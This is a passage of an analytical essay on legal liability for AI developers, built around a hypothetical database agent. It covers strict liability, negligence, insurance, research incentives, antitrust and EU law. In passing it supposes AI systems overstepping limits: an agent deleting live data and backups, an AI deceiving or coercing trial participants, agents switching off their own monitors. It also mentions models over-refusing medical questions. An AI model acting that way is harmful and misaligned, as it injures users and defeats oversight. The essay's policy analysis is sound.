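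### Activities with wide public benefits

Strict liability could also make companies too cautious. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit may abandon something worth doing. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially likely for foundation models because they have so many uses. A developer liable whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might make its model refuse questions about doses far too often. He adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

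Shavell had addressed this objection in his 2018 article, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argued that public benefits do not make negligence the better rule, because governments can combine strict liability with subsidies. Weil agrees, and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits the public. He regards excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause as a badly targeted subsidy.

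Ramakrishnan replies that subsidies cannot be targeted finely enough. Suppose the database agent can repair damaged records automatically. The feature earns its maker $1 million a year, gives patients another $3 million of benefit that nobody pays for, and causes $2 million of expected harm. Society gains a net $2 million, but under strict liability the maker would lose $1 million, so it switches the feature off. A general grant of $3 million would not change this, because the maker could keep the grant and still save $1 million by switching the feature off. Only a subsidy for that particular feature would work. A government would need great expertise to design such subsidies for everything a model can do, and Ramakrishnan doubts that legislatures will try.

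He is right about general grants, but the example changes if hidden precautions are available. Suppose $500,000 of extra testing would reduce the expected harm from $2 million to $300,000. Under strict liability, the maker would test and keep the feature, earning $200,000. Under negligence, it would keep the feature without testing, leaving society $1.2 million worse off than under strict liability. Weil argues more generally that if developers can make their systems much safer without losing much of the benefit, liability mostly pushes them to do so. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest where no such precaution exists and the public receives much of the benefit free, as with openly published models. It is weaker for an agent that businesses buy, because the price reflects much of its value.

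*The Domain of Torts* argues that courts apply the Hand formula when the benefit of a harmful activity is public. A court that does so would tend to favor negligence for widely useful AI systems, regardless of how negligence affects testing.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed a way to make companies pay for catastrophes that would bankrupt them. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer harm of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred would receive $20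 million in punitive damages.

American courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let these far exceed compensation, but in Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He argues that state courts and legislatures have the power to change these rules.

The proposal also works only if near misses are common, as Weil acknowledges. In Ramakrishnan's example, if ten near misses reached court for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $20 billion to make the developer bear the full $200 billion. A developer with $5 billion could pay the necessary awards only if at least 40 near misses reached court for every catastrophe.

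The incentive to take hidden precautions depends heavily on how juries estimate the risk. In his interview with Filan, Weil says juries should ask what the company should have thought the risk was when it deployed the system. He believes rough estimates would be good enough if they were not biased in one direction. But a jury that cannot tell deep testing from shallow testing may assign the same risk to both. Testing would still pay if it made near misses rarer, but a maker could achieve that by training the agent out of the particular mistakes that lead to lawsuits, without finding out why it ignores the label on a live database. Weil accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

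### Compulsory insurance

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium covers losses he would never have had to pay. Weil therefore suggests that legislatures make insurance compulsory for AI companies and require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its system.

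The effect of compulsory insurance on hidden precautions depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the maker of the database agent must insure the full $100 million. An insurer that can tell how deeply the maker tests will charge $6 million without deep testing and $2 million with it. The maker can then save $4 million in premiums by spending $2 million on deep testing, so it tests deeply even if its own assets are only $20 million. An insurer that can't tell will charge $6 million either way, and the maker won't test deeply. A maker with $100 million of its own would have done so under strict liability without insurance, so compulsory insurance removes its incentive when the insurer can't observe testing.

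Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training than if its own $200 million were at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require companies to hold minimum assets, so that their own money is at risk. But this rule excludes some small firms whose activities are worth the harm they may cause.

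Insurers have some advantages over courts in judging hidden precautions. They can inspect a company before any accident and make access a condition of cover. They can also set a premium from an informed estimate of the risk, without having to prove that a precaution was inadequate. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives the example of the American nuclear industry, whose insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a separate industry body, also inspects plants. It once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing their board and the regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored.

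Trout expects insurers to study AI developers just as closely, because catastrophes are too rare for them to set premiums from past claims. He concedes that pricing and monitoring alone will not produce enough care, but he also expects insurers to fund safety research and press for stricter regulation. An insurer could run thousands of simulated sessions on the database agent to learn something about how well the maker had tested it, but would have more trouble telling how carefully a researcher had followed up a strange result.

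The nuclear system also limits what companies owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear operators' liability and required them to insure up to the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI, arguing that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so their developers should bear even the largest risks. Trout favours a cap because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, but would set it well above what developers could pay themselves.

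Insurers may be unwilling to cover enough. Weil told Filan that existing policies cover at most about $10 billion. If Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer bought that much coverage from an insurer that could observe everything, it would move from the basic regime to the advanced one. The comprehensive regime would still cost it too much.

Insurance also cannot make up for damages that victims never recover. As Weil and Arnold point out, premiums stop tracking risk if companies escape liability for some of the harm they cause. If the clinics recover only 40 percent of their losses, deep testing prevents $4 million of harm but saves the insurer only $1.6 million. Even an insurer that could see every test would not offer a discount large enough to cover the $2 million cost of testing.

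## The economic model: research into unknown failure modes

Unlike a confirmation step, which starts preventing accidents as soon as the agent maker installs it, research prevents accidents only when someone acts on its findings. If a month of research shows that an agent has a dangerous fault, the maker still has to retrain, restrict or withdraw the agent. If the research shows that the fault doesn't exist, the maker has spent the money without making anyone safer. Research is still worth paying for when it keeps the maker from ignoring a real fault or fixing one that doesn't exist.

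Shavell (1992) modelled this choice in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. In the model, a company does not know whether an accident would cause small or large harm, but it can find out before deciding how careful to be. Strict liability leads the company to gather the information whenever it is worth its cost to society, and then to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on what courts expect a careful company to have known.

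### A study that costs $1 million

Suppose engineers at the agent maker suspect that, on very long tasks, the database agent starts to treat backup copies as clutter and deletes them. They estimate a 20 percent chance that the agent has this failure mode. If it does, the expected harm to the clinics is $30 million, and retraining the agent to remove the failure mode would cost $8 million. A $1 million study would determine whether the agent has it.

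The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars. Studying first has an expected cost of $2.6 million because the maker pays $1 million for the study and has a 20 percent chance of having to spend another $8 million.

| Maker's choice | Total social cost (also the maker's cost under strict liability) | Maker's cost under negligence judged by what it knew | Maker's cost under negligence with a duty to investigate |
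|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Retrain without studying | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Study, then retrain if necessary | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Under strict liability, the maker does the study first. It would pay up to $4.4 million for the study because there is a 20 percent chance that the study will let it replace $30 million of harm with $8 million of retraining. As with deep testing, no court has to judge the research. This result assumes that no statute excuses the maker for defects nobody could have discovered.

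Research is the first precaution a maker drops when victims recover only part of their losses. If the clinics recover 35 percent, the maker would still retrain an agent it knew to be faulty, because retraining would cost $8 million and liability would cost $10.5 million. But it wouldn't study the agent to find out whether it was faulty, because studying first would cost $2.6 million and doing nothing would cost $2.1 million. The study would be worthwhile to the maker only if the clinics recovered more than about 43 percent.

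*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) analyses how insurance complicates the decision for companies that dislike risk. A company that has not looked can buy insurance at a price based on the average danger. A company that looks takes a gamble, because it may learn that it needs expensive precautions. In the example, only a very cautious maker would pay a fixed $6 million premium to avoid a gamble that costs $2.6 million on average. An insurer could also remove the gamble by charging $1.6 million and paying for any retraining the study showed was needed. The paper describes a policy of this kind, but the insurer must be able to observe both what the company has learned and what precautions it takes.

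### When ignorance costs the maker nothing

Suppose a court judges whether the maker took due care only by what it actually knew. Before the study, the Hand formula does not require retraining, because retraining costs $8 million and the expected harm is $6 million. A maker that has not run the study therefore owes nothing when the backups disappear. If it runs the study and finds the fault, it must retrain, so even a free study would leave it $1.6 million worse off on average.

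The incentive reverses if the engineers' suspicion is stronger. At a 30 percent chance, the expected harm would be $9 million, and due care would require the maker to retrain even without a study. The maker would then study first, at an average cost of $3.4 million, in the hope of avoiding the $8 million cost of retraining. Bajtelsmit and Thistle state the general condition: a company benefits from staying ignorant when informed companies would have to spend more on care, on average, than uninformed ones. This matches Shavell's result for companies that are indifferent to risk.

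Companies can therefore benefit from not investigating failure modes that look improbable, even if those failures would be very harmful. Much alignment work beyond industry custom investigates such failure modes, since companies tend to test first for the failures they expect.

### A duty to investigate

American courts sometimes consider what a company should have known, called constructive knowledge, as well as what it actually knew. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it.

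Shavell considered a rule of this type, which he called complete negligence. Under it, a company that fails to inform itself is negligent whatever other precautions it takes. Doing nothing then costs the maker $6 million, as under strict liability, so it commissions the study. But this incentive depends on courts recognising that a careful maker would have done so. If the maker expects courts to reach that conclusion in only 40 percent of cases, its expected cost of doing nothing is $2.4 million, which is less than the cost of studying.

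Courts could avoid judging a company's decision whether to study by holding every company to the care that a fully informed company would take. This rule can lead companies to do too much research. Suppose retraining would reduce the expected harm from $30 million to $10 million instead of removing it. The study would then be worth at most $2.4 million to society. The maker would pay up to $4.4 million for it, because a maker that finds the fault and retrains the agent owes nothing for the remaining $10 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute the general point to a 1992 article by Louis Kaplow and Shavell on legal advice.

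When courts cannot judge the depth of research, too little research is the more likely problem. Suppose the maker could run a shallow study for $200,000 that would detect the failure mode only half the time. If a court accepts any study as sufficient, the maker's expected cost, including any retraining, is $1 million with the shallow study and $2.6 million with the full one. The maker chooses the shallow study, and the clinics bear $3 million of expected harm. A study designed to find nothing would be cheaper still. Under strict liability, the maker would also pay for the harm, raising the expected cost of the shallow study to $4 million, so it would choose the full one. A duty to investigate therefore lets courts verify that research was done, but the quality of that research remains a hidden precaution.

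A plaintiff would also have to prove that the missing research would have made a difference. Weil argues that this will often be impossible, because nobody can trace the path from an omitted test to a particular malfunction inside an opaque model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of plausible claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident happened, a court could infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help the clinics if they could first show that the maker should have studied long tasks, but it would not help the court decide how thorough the study had to be.

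This analysis assumes that someone suspected the failure mode. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) considers harms that nobody has yet imagined, and favours negligence. A lawsuit under either rule alerts other companies to the new danger, but a court applying negligence also announces a new standard of care, from which companies can infer how likely the harm is. This benefit comes only after the first accident, so it gives the first maker no reason to look for the danger beforehand. Companies may also learn little from the verdict. Ramakrishnan notes that juries usually decide breach and causation together in a single general verdict, which need not identify the precaution that the defendant should have taken.

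### Findings as evidence

In the example, the study's only effect is to inform the maker. In practice, research also creates records, which can deter companies from doing research just as they can deter testing. Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate their products' dangers, since bad results can damage their reputation, and that tort law gives them more. A company can present its research to a jury as proof of diligence, but the same research can help a plaintiff prove causation and obtain punitive damages. In other industries, regulators counteract these incentives by requiring tests and disclosure. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, although he notes that California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols.

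The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described the same incentive among makers of toxic products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, traced it to the rule that victims must prove causation. If nobody has tested a chemical, its victims may have no evidence to begin a case. Wagner (2004) added that the law does not generally require companies to assess the harm they may be doing, and burdens them with more regulation if they do. When the stakes are high, she wrote, companies also spend money to discredit public research. Wagner (2023), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, found that many corporations had delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the science that plaintiffs depend on.

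Victims must prove causation under strict liability too, so abolishing the fault requirement would not remove this incentive. How much the incentive matters for AI agents depends on the type of harm. A chemical may cause a disease that appears decades later and has many other possible causes. An agent that deletes a live database usually leaves a log, so the clinics don't need propensity research to prove what happened. They would need that research if the agent had slowly corrupted their records, or if they had blamed the missing backups on their own staff.

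Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability would be at most a partial solution, because evidence of culpability would still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. He also thinks strict liability would make evidence of causation more dangerous to a company, because such evidence would lead to liability even if the company had been careful.

In the example, a maker under strict liability will still commission the study if a bad result would expose it to less than $17 million in damages after it had paid for retraining. Suppose retraining left $3 million of expected harm, and juries increased damages because the maker had known of the fault. The juries would have to multiply damages more than fivefold before the maker preferred not to do the study. Punitive damages alone are therefore unlikely to deter a maker from research if it expects to fix most of what it finds. They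 are a greater deterrent where a finding is ambiguous or no good fix exists, because the maker would then have a record of the danger without having reduced it much.

Past harm can change the result more easily. Suppose the failure mode, if it exists, has already cost clinics $40 million, and they could trace these losses to the agent only with the study's results. Under strict liability, studying would then cost the maker $10.6 million on average, so it would prefer not to study. Under negligence judged by actual knowledge, the past victims would recover nothing, because the maker did not know of the fault when it harmed them. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that strict liability can make a discovery more expensive. The problem is smaller for research on an agent that nobody has used yet, unless the results would also implicate an older version.

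Strict liability may be better than negligence for the company's reputation. A plaintiff who must prove negligence has to search the company's internal discussions for signs of carelessness, and may publicise them. Ramakrishnan accepts that a plaintiff who need not prove fault has less reason to do this, although the prospect of punitive damages still gives them some reason. Researchers may therefore write more freely under strict liability. The company still has little reason to publish their findings, unless a warning would prevent harm it would otherwise have to pay for.

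*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) is more optimistic about records, arguing that documenting risk management reduces a responsible developer's liability. It cites research in which judges, attorneys and insurers said good documentation could do this for nuclear operators. Ramakrishnan makes a related point in favour of negligence, which is that a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that exceeding best practice in testing offers some protection in court. This protection is most valuable to a company that finds little or fixes what it finds, but it does not encourage a company to look for a fault it would rather not have on record. *Catastrophic Liability* itself describes how Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance.

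The law could instead penalise the failure to test, even before anyone is injured. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposed this for chemicals, by treating inadequate testing as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community. Victims would not have to prove that a chemical had made them ill, so a manufacturer could not protect itself by remaining ignorant of the chemical's effects. If the proposal were applied to AI agents, courts would still have to decide how much testing was adequate.

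### Investment in safer technology

Companies also do research to make precautions cheaper or more effective. Economists have modelled this mainly for pollution. According to Endres and Friehe's *Led on the Wrong Track*, polluters choose the socially best innovation under strict liability, but under negligence they may innovate too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

The database agent illustrates how a maker could choose the wrong research project. Suppose the maker's researchers have time for only one of two equally expensive projects. The first would cut the cost of the precautions that courts require by $1.5 million. The second would remove $5 million of the expected harm that remains after the maker has taken those precautions. A careful maker chooses the first project under negligence, because it does not pay for the remaining harm, but chooses the second under strict liability,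 because it does.

In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) show that when a court cannot verify what a new technology costs to adopt, no standard of due care will lead companies to make the best decisions about adopting it. Courts can improve those decisions by adjusting the standard to the technology a company uses. In a 2013 version of the paper, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recommended strict liability where the injurer could adopt technology that reduces harm, and negligence where the victim could. They also advised courts applying negligence to look mainly at the safety a company achieves and less at what it spends.

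A maker might, for example, meet the standard of care by spending $4 million a year on human review. With a monitor costing $2 million a year, it could provide the same safety with only $1 million of review. The maker saves $1 million a year by installing the monitor if the court requires a level of safety, but the monitor is an extra expense if the court requires $4 million of review. Judging the level of safety is practical for a factory whose emissions an inspector can measure, but much harder for an agent that fails once in tens of thousands of sessions.

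Research on self-driving cars reaches a similar conclusion to most of the pollution models. In the model from *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021), strict liability for both human drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient investment in safety research than negligence does.

Strict liability loses some of this advantage if companies care too little about the future. Endres, Bertram and Rundshagen (2007), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, compared it with an ordinary negligence rule and with one that also sets a technology standard. They found that the ranking of the rules depended on how much companies' discounting of future costs and benefits differed from society's. In the backup example, a maker that counted each dollar of future damages as 40 cents would skip the study even under strict liability, because doing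 nothing would seem to cost only $2.4 million. In a companion paper, Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008) found that negligence with a well-chosen standard is also less sensitive than strict liability to another distortion, which arises because a company's research benefits others.

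## Safety knowledge that benefits competitors

Under strict liability, an agent maker pays for the harm its own agents cause, but it gets no credit for harm that other companies avoid by using what it has learned. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one company pays for research and others benefit without paying. Because of this spillover, a maker would do too little of the research that its rivals can use, even if it could pay every judgment and all its victims were fully compensated.

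### A study that no company will pay for alone

Suppose four companies of equal size sell database agents, and all four have noticed that their agents delete too much on long tasks. A $10 million study would show why this happens and how to correct it through training. Using the results would lower each company's expected liability by $4 million, after the cost of retraining. Under strict liability with full compensation, the study is worth $16 million to society, which is $6 million more than it costs. But a company that paid for it alone would spend $10 million to save $4 million, so none does.

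A company responsible for more than 62.5 percent of the harm would pay for the study by itself. At 70 percent, for example, it would save $11.2 million. Whether anyone does the research can therefore depend on which company in the supply chain the law holds responsible. If most database agents run on one developer's model, that developer has a reason to do the research when courts make it pay for the harm, but no company does when courts divide the same liability among dozens of firms that build agents on the model. An insurer that covered all four companies would save $16 million in claims, so it would also gain from the study unless competition forced it to cut premiums before it had recovered the cost.

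The companies could also split the cost of the research, each spending $2.5 million to save $4 million. But each would gain more if the other three paid for the research and published the results. Three companies would pay about $3.3 million each, which is still less than they would save, but two would have to pay $5 million each and would not go ahead. One company can therefore refuse to join without making the research unprofitable for the others, and all four may delay in the hope of being that one. The three that pay could withhold the results from the fourth, but its agents would then go on causing $4 million of avoidable harm.

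Negligence usually gives companies even less reason to do such research. If courts ignore the research and hold careful companies liable after only a quarter of accidents, the results save each company $1 million, which is less than even a quarter of the research cost.

The exception is when a court requires the research. Suppose a $10 million study would reduce the expected harm from each company's agents from $12 million to $8 million. A company that would be negligent without the study would spend $10 million on it to avoid $12 million in damages. Negligence then deals with spillovers better than strict liability does, as Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram found for pollution. But the court must be able to tell the study from a cheap imitation. The advantage also disappears if, as Kahan argued, a negligent company owes damages only for the $4 million of harm that the study would have prevented.

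### How far different kinds of research spread

Some findings are much more useful to rivals than others. A rival may be able to apply a general training method to its own models from a description alone. Rivals can learn where to look from a published failure mode, but each must still check whether its own agent has the fault and remove it. Rivals have to adapt a test suite to their own tools, and the suite loses value if developers train their models on its contents. A fix specific to one model, such as a filter for a command that only that model misreads, is useless to anyone else.

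The table gives invented values for the four-company example. Each value is the expected harm avoided, in millions of dollars, minus the company's costs of using the research.

| Research | Benefit to the company that does it | Benefit to each of three rivals | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training method | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Published failure mode | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Published test suite | 4 | 2 | 10 |
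| Fix specific to one model | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Under strict liability, the company would spend up to $4 million on any of these. That is the right limit for the model-specific fix, but only a quarter of what the training method is worth. Strict liability therefore encourages companies to favour narrow fixes. If a company must choose between a fix that saves it $4 million and a general method that saves all four companies $3 million each, it will choose the fix, although the method prevents three times as much harm. Much propensity research and behavioural robustness work is at the general end of this range, because models trained in similar ways may share bad tendencies.

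Weil argues that strict liability encourages developers to look for new ways to reduce risk, whereas negligence and detailed regulation mostly enforce established ones. In the example, the company has this incentive only for the quarter of the benefit that it keeps. Weil accepts that alignment and safety research also suffers from a public goods problem, which liability alone does not solve.

### Secrecy, and research that pays for itself

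A company that keeps its results secret expects to pay less in damages than its rivals do, so it can undercut them. Suppose this brings it $7 million in profit, all taken from the other three companies. With the $4 million of avoided liability, the study is worth $11 million to the company, more than its $10 million cost, so the company runs it. But the rivals' agents remain as dangerous as before. Society has spent $10 million and prevented $4 million of harm, plus whatever harm customers prevent by switching to the safer agent.

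Selling the results would be better. If each of its three rivals paid $3 million, the company would collect $9 million on top of its own $4 million saving, and all four agents would become safer. But a rival cannot tell what a finding is worth until it has seen it, and by then it may no longer need to buy it.

Secrecy also keeps findings from plaintiffs. This especially troubles Ramakrishnan because society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks of their own systems.

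Some safety research also raises profits by improving the product. Customers prefer an agent that leaves live data alone, and a training method that makes an agent follow instructions more closely may also help it finish more tasks. Under strict liability, the $10 million study would be worth funding if it raised a company's profits by more than $6 million in this way. If courts applied negligence as in the example above, the results would save the company only $1 million in liability, so the extra profit would have to exceed $9 million. But customers pay only for safety they notice, so a company has little commercial reason to study faults that slowly corrupt the clinics' records. And a company has the most reason to hide a safety method that also makes its product better than its rivals'.

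### Estimates of the gap

Economists have measured the gap between social and private returns for research in general. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) tried to separate two effects of one company's research on others. It gives them ideas they can use, and it takes customers from them. If the second effect were larger, companies might be doing too much research. In data on 705 American companies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, the benefit from shared ideas was larger.

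Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They counted two companies as technologically close if they held patents in similar fields, and as market rivals if they sold in the same industries. Rising demand can increase both a company's research spending and its productivity, so they used differences in research tax credits to isolate the effect of the research. They estimated that additional research returned 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the company that paid for it, a ratio of about four to one. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio had risen from three to four.

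The benefits in the four-company example have the same ratio only because the example has four equal companies. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI safety research. The gap could be wider, since research that mainly protects third parties attracts few customers. It could also be narrower, because companies can keep some findings secret and a few large developers may account for most of the harm.

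### Safety work that companies have shared

AI companies publish some research that their competitors can use. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why certain traits spread in a model during reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The researchers came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors, and from two safety research organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Other developers can use nearly all of a theory this general, so avoiding liability is unlikely to be the main reason the two companies let their staff work on it. Researchers' wish to publish and concern about safety are more likely reasons.

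Companies also share information less publicly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged several exchanges among its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). These cases show that companies will share some safety work without a legal duty. They don't show how much research the companies withhold, or how much they never begin because rivals would benefit.

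### Subsidies, prizes and public institutes

Weil suggests prizes, other subsidies and direct government investment to address the public goods problem. In the example, a government could get one company to run the study by contributing just over $6 million, on condition that the company publishes the results. Lucking and colleagues report that studies of research subsidies have generally found positive effects.

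A tax credit at a single rate would be less precise than a grant because it would subsidize a model-specific fix, which the company would have paid for anyway, as generously as a general training method. Companies could also relabel product research as safety research, and a tax authority could hardly object when one project serves both purposes. A grant-maker can choose which project to fund but, like a court, can hardly judge how carefully the researchers work.

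A prize avoids that problem by paying only for success, so it has to be larger. If the study had an 80 percent chance of working, a company would need a prize of more than $8.5 million, because it would receive nothing in the other 20 percent of cases. Prizes suit training methods whose effects a judge can measure on fresh tests. They are less suited to searching for unknown failure modes, because a careful search may find nothing.

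A public institute can do safety research itself and publish it freely because it has no product to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Just Security reports that the institute estimates the lag at four to seven months for mid-2026. A single company would have little reason to pay for a comparison that helps everyone. But an institute may lack access to the training data and internal tools that would explain a fault.

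Publicly funded knowledge prevents accidents only if companies apply it, and the liability rule still affects whether they do. Once the results are free, a company under strict liability saves $4 million by using them, but a company under negligence may not bother if no court could tell whether it had used them properly.

### Joint research and antitrust law

Sharing the cost among the four companies needs no public money, but it requires competitors to cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them.

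A joint study of why agents delete backups doesn't limit anyone's output, so it should fall under the rule of reason. Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk proposed in Lawfare in March 2026 that the antitrust agencies explicitly state that the rule of reason applies to good-faith safety research. The Mercatus Center has also asked the agencies for clearer guidance on research joint ventures and safety testing.

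Just Security argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules now deters even useful cooperation. In late 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and requests for official advice often take months. Companies can notify the government of joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but this procedure suits formal contracts better than an urgent call between researchers at different companies. The $10 million study would therefore fit it better than most safety exchanges do.

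Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, gave some direct evidence of the deterrent when he testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect it, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The Just Security article is not neutral, because its writers had developed a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of a bill. The article acknowledges that rivalry also limits cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves companies more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

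An agreement to slow down is much riskier under antitrust law than joint research. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court might treat it as a limit on output, which would make it illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might be a weak defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, who had banned competitive bidding because they said price competition would endanger the public. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that combines research sharing with a pause. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. He points out that the features that would make the pact effective, such as firm commitments and verification, would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

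### The slowdown lawsuit and the proposed exemption

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Because the suit challenges an agreement to slow down, it doesn't directly threaten joint research, but it may make company lawyers warier of any safety talks between rivals.

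Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. The request met resistance from several directions:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
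- The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, as the September suit shows. Companies sharing information about cyberattacks had the same problem. The agencies reassured them in 2014, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

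In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill modelled on that exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to attach a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information, staff, data and computing resources to address listed risks. It would also permit agreed delays if the companies first notified the Justice Department. The government could still seek an injunction if the cooperation was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

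The bill would help some joint safety research more than others. The risks it lists include AI that escapes human oversight, helps to build weapons or disrupts critical infrastructure. A joint study of agents that switch off their own monitors would probably qualify, but one of agents that erase dental appointments probably would not. Companies would also have to prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the work serving other ends. A joint study could therefore lose its protection if it also made the companies' agents noticeably easier to sell.

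## The development risk defence in statutes and court decisions

In the strict liability calculations so far, an agent maker pays for every fault in its agent, including those nobody could have found. European law exempts such faults through the development risk defence, under which a producer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. To apply the defence, a court must decide what was knowable, which it usually does not have to do under strict liability.

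### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It also counts software as a product, while American courts have yet to settle whether software is one. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

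Information is not a product either. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner (2026) explains that the directive therefore does not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even if the advice injures someone. An agent that deletes files does more than convey information, so this exclusion should rarely protect its maker.

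The dental clinics could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it, and only for data that they do not use professionally. The clinics would have to rely on other national law, such as negligence. If the maker also sold a consumer version of the agent to sort family photographs, and it erased somebody's collection, the owner could claim under the directive.

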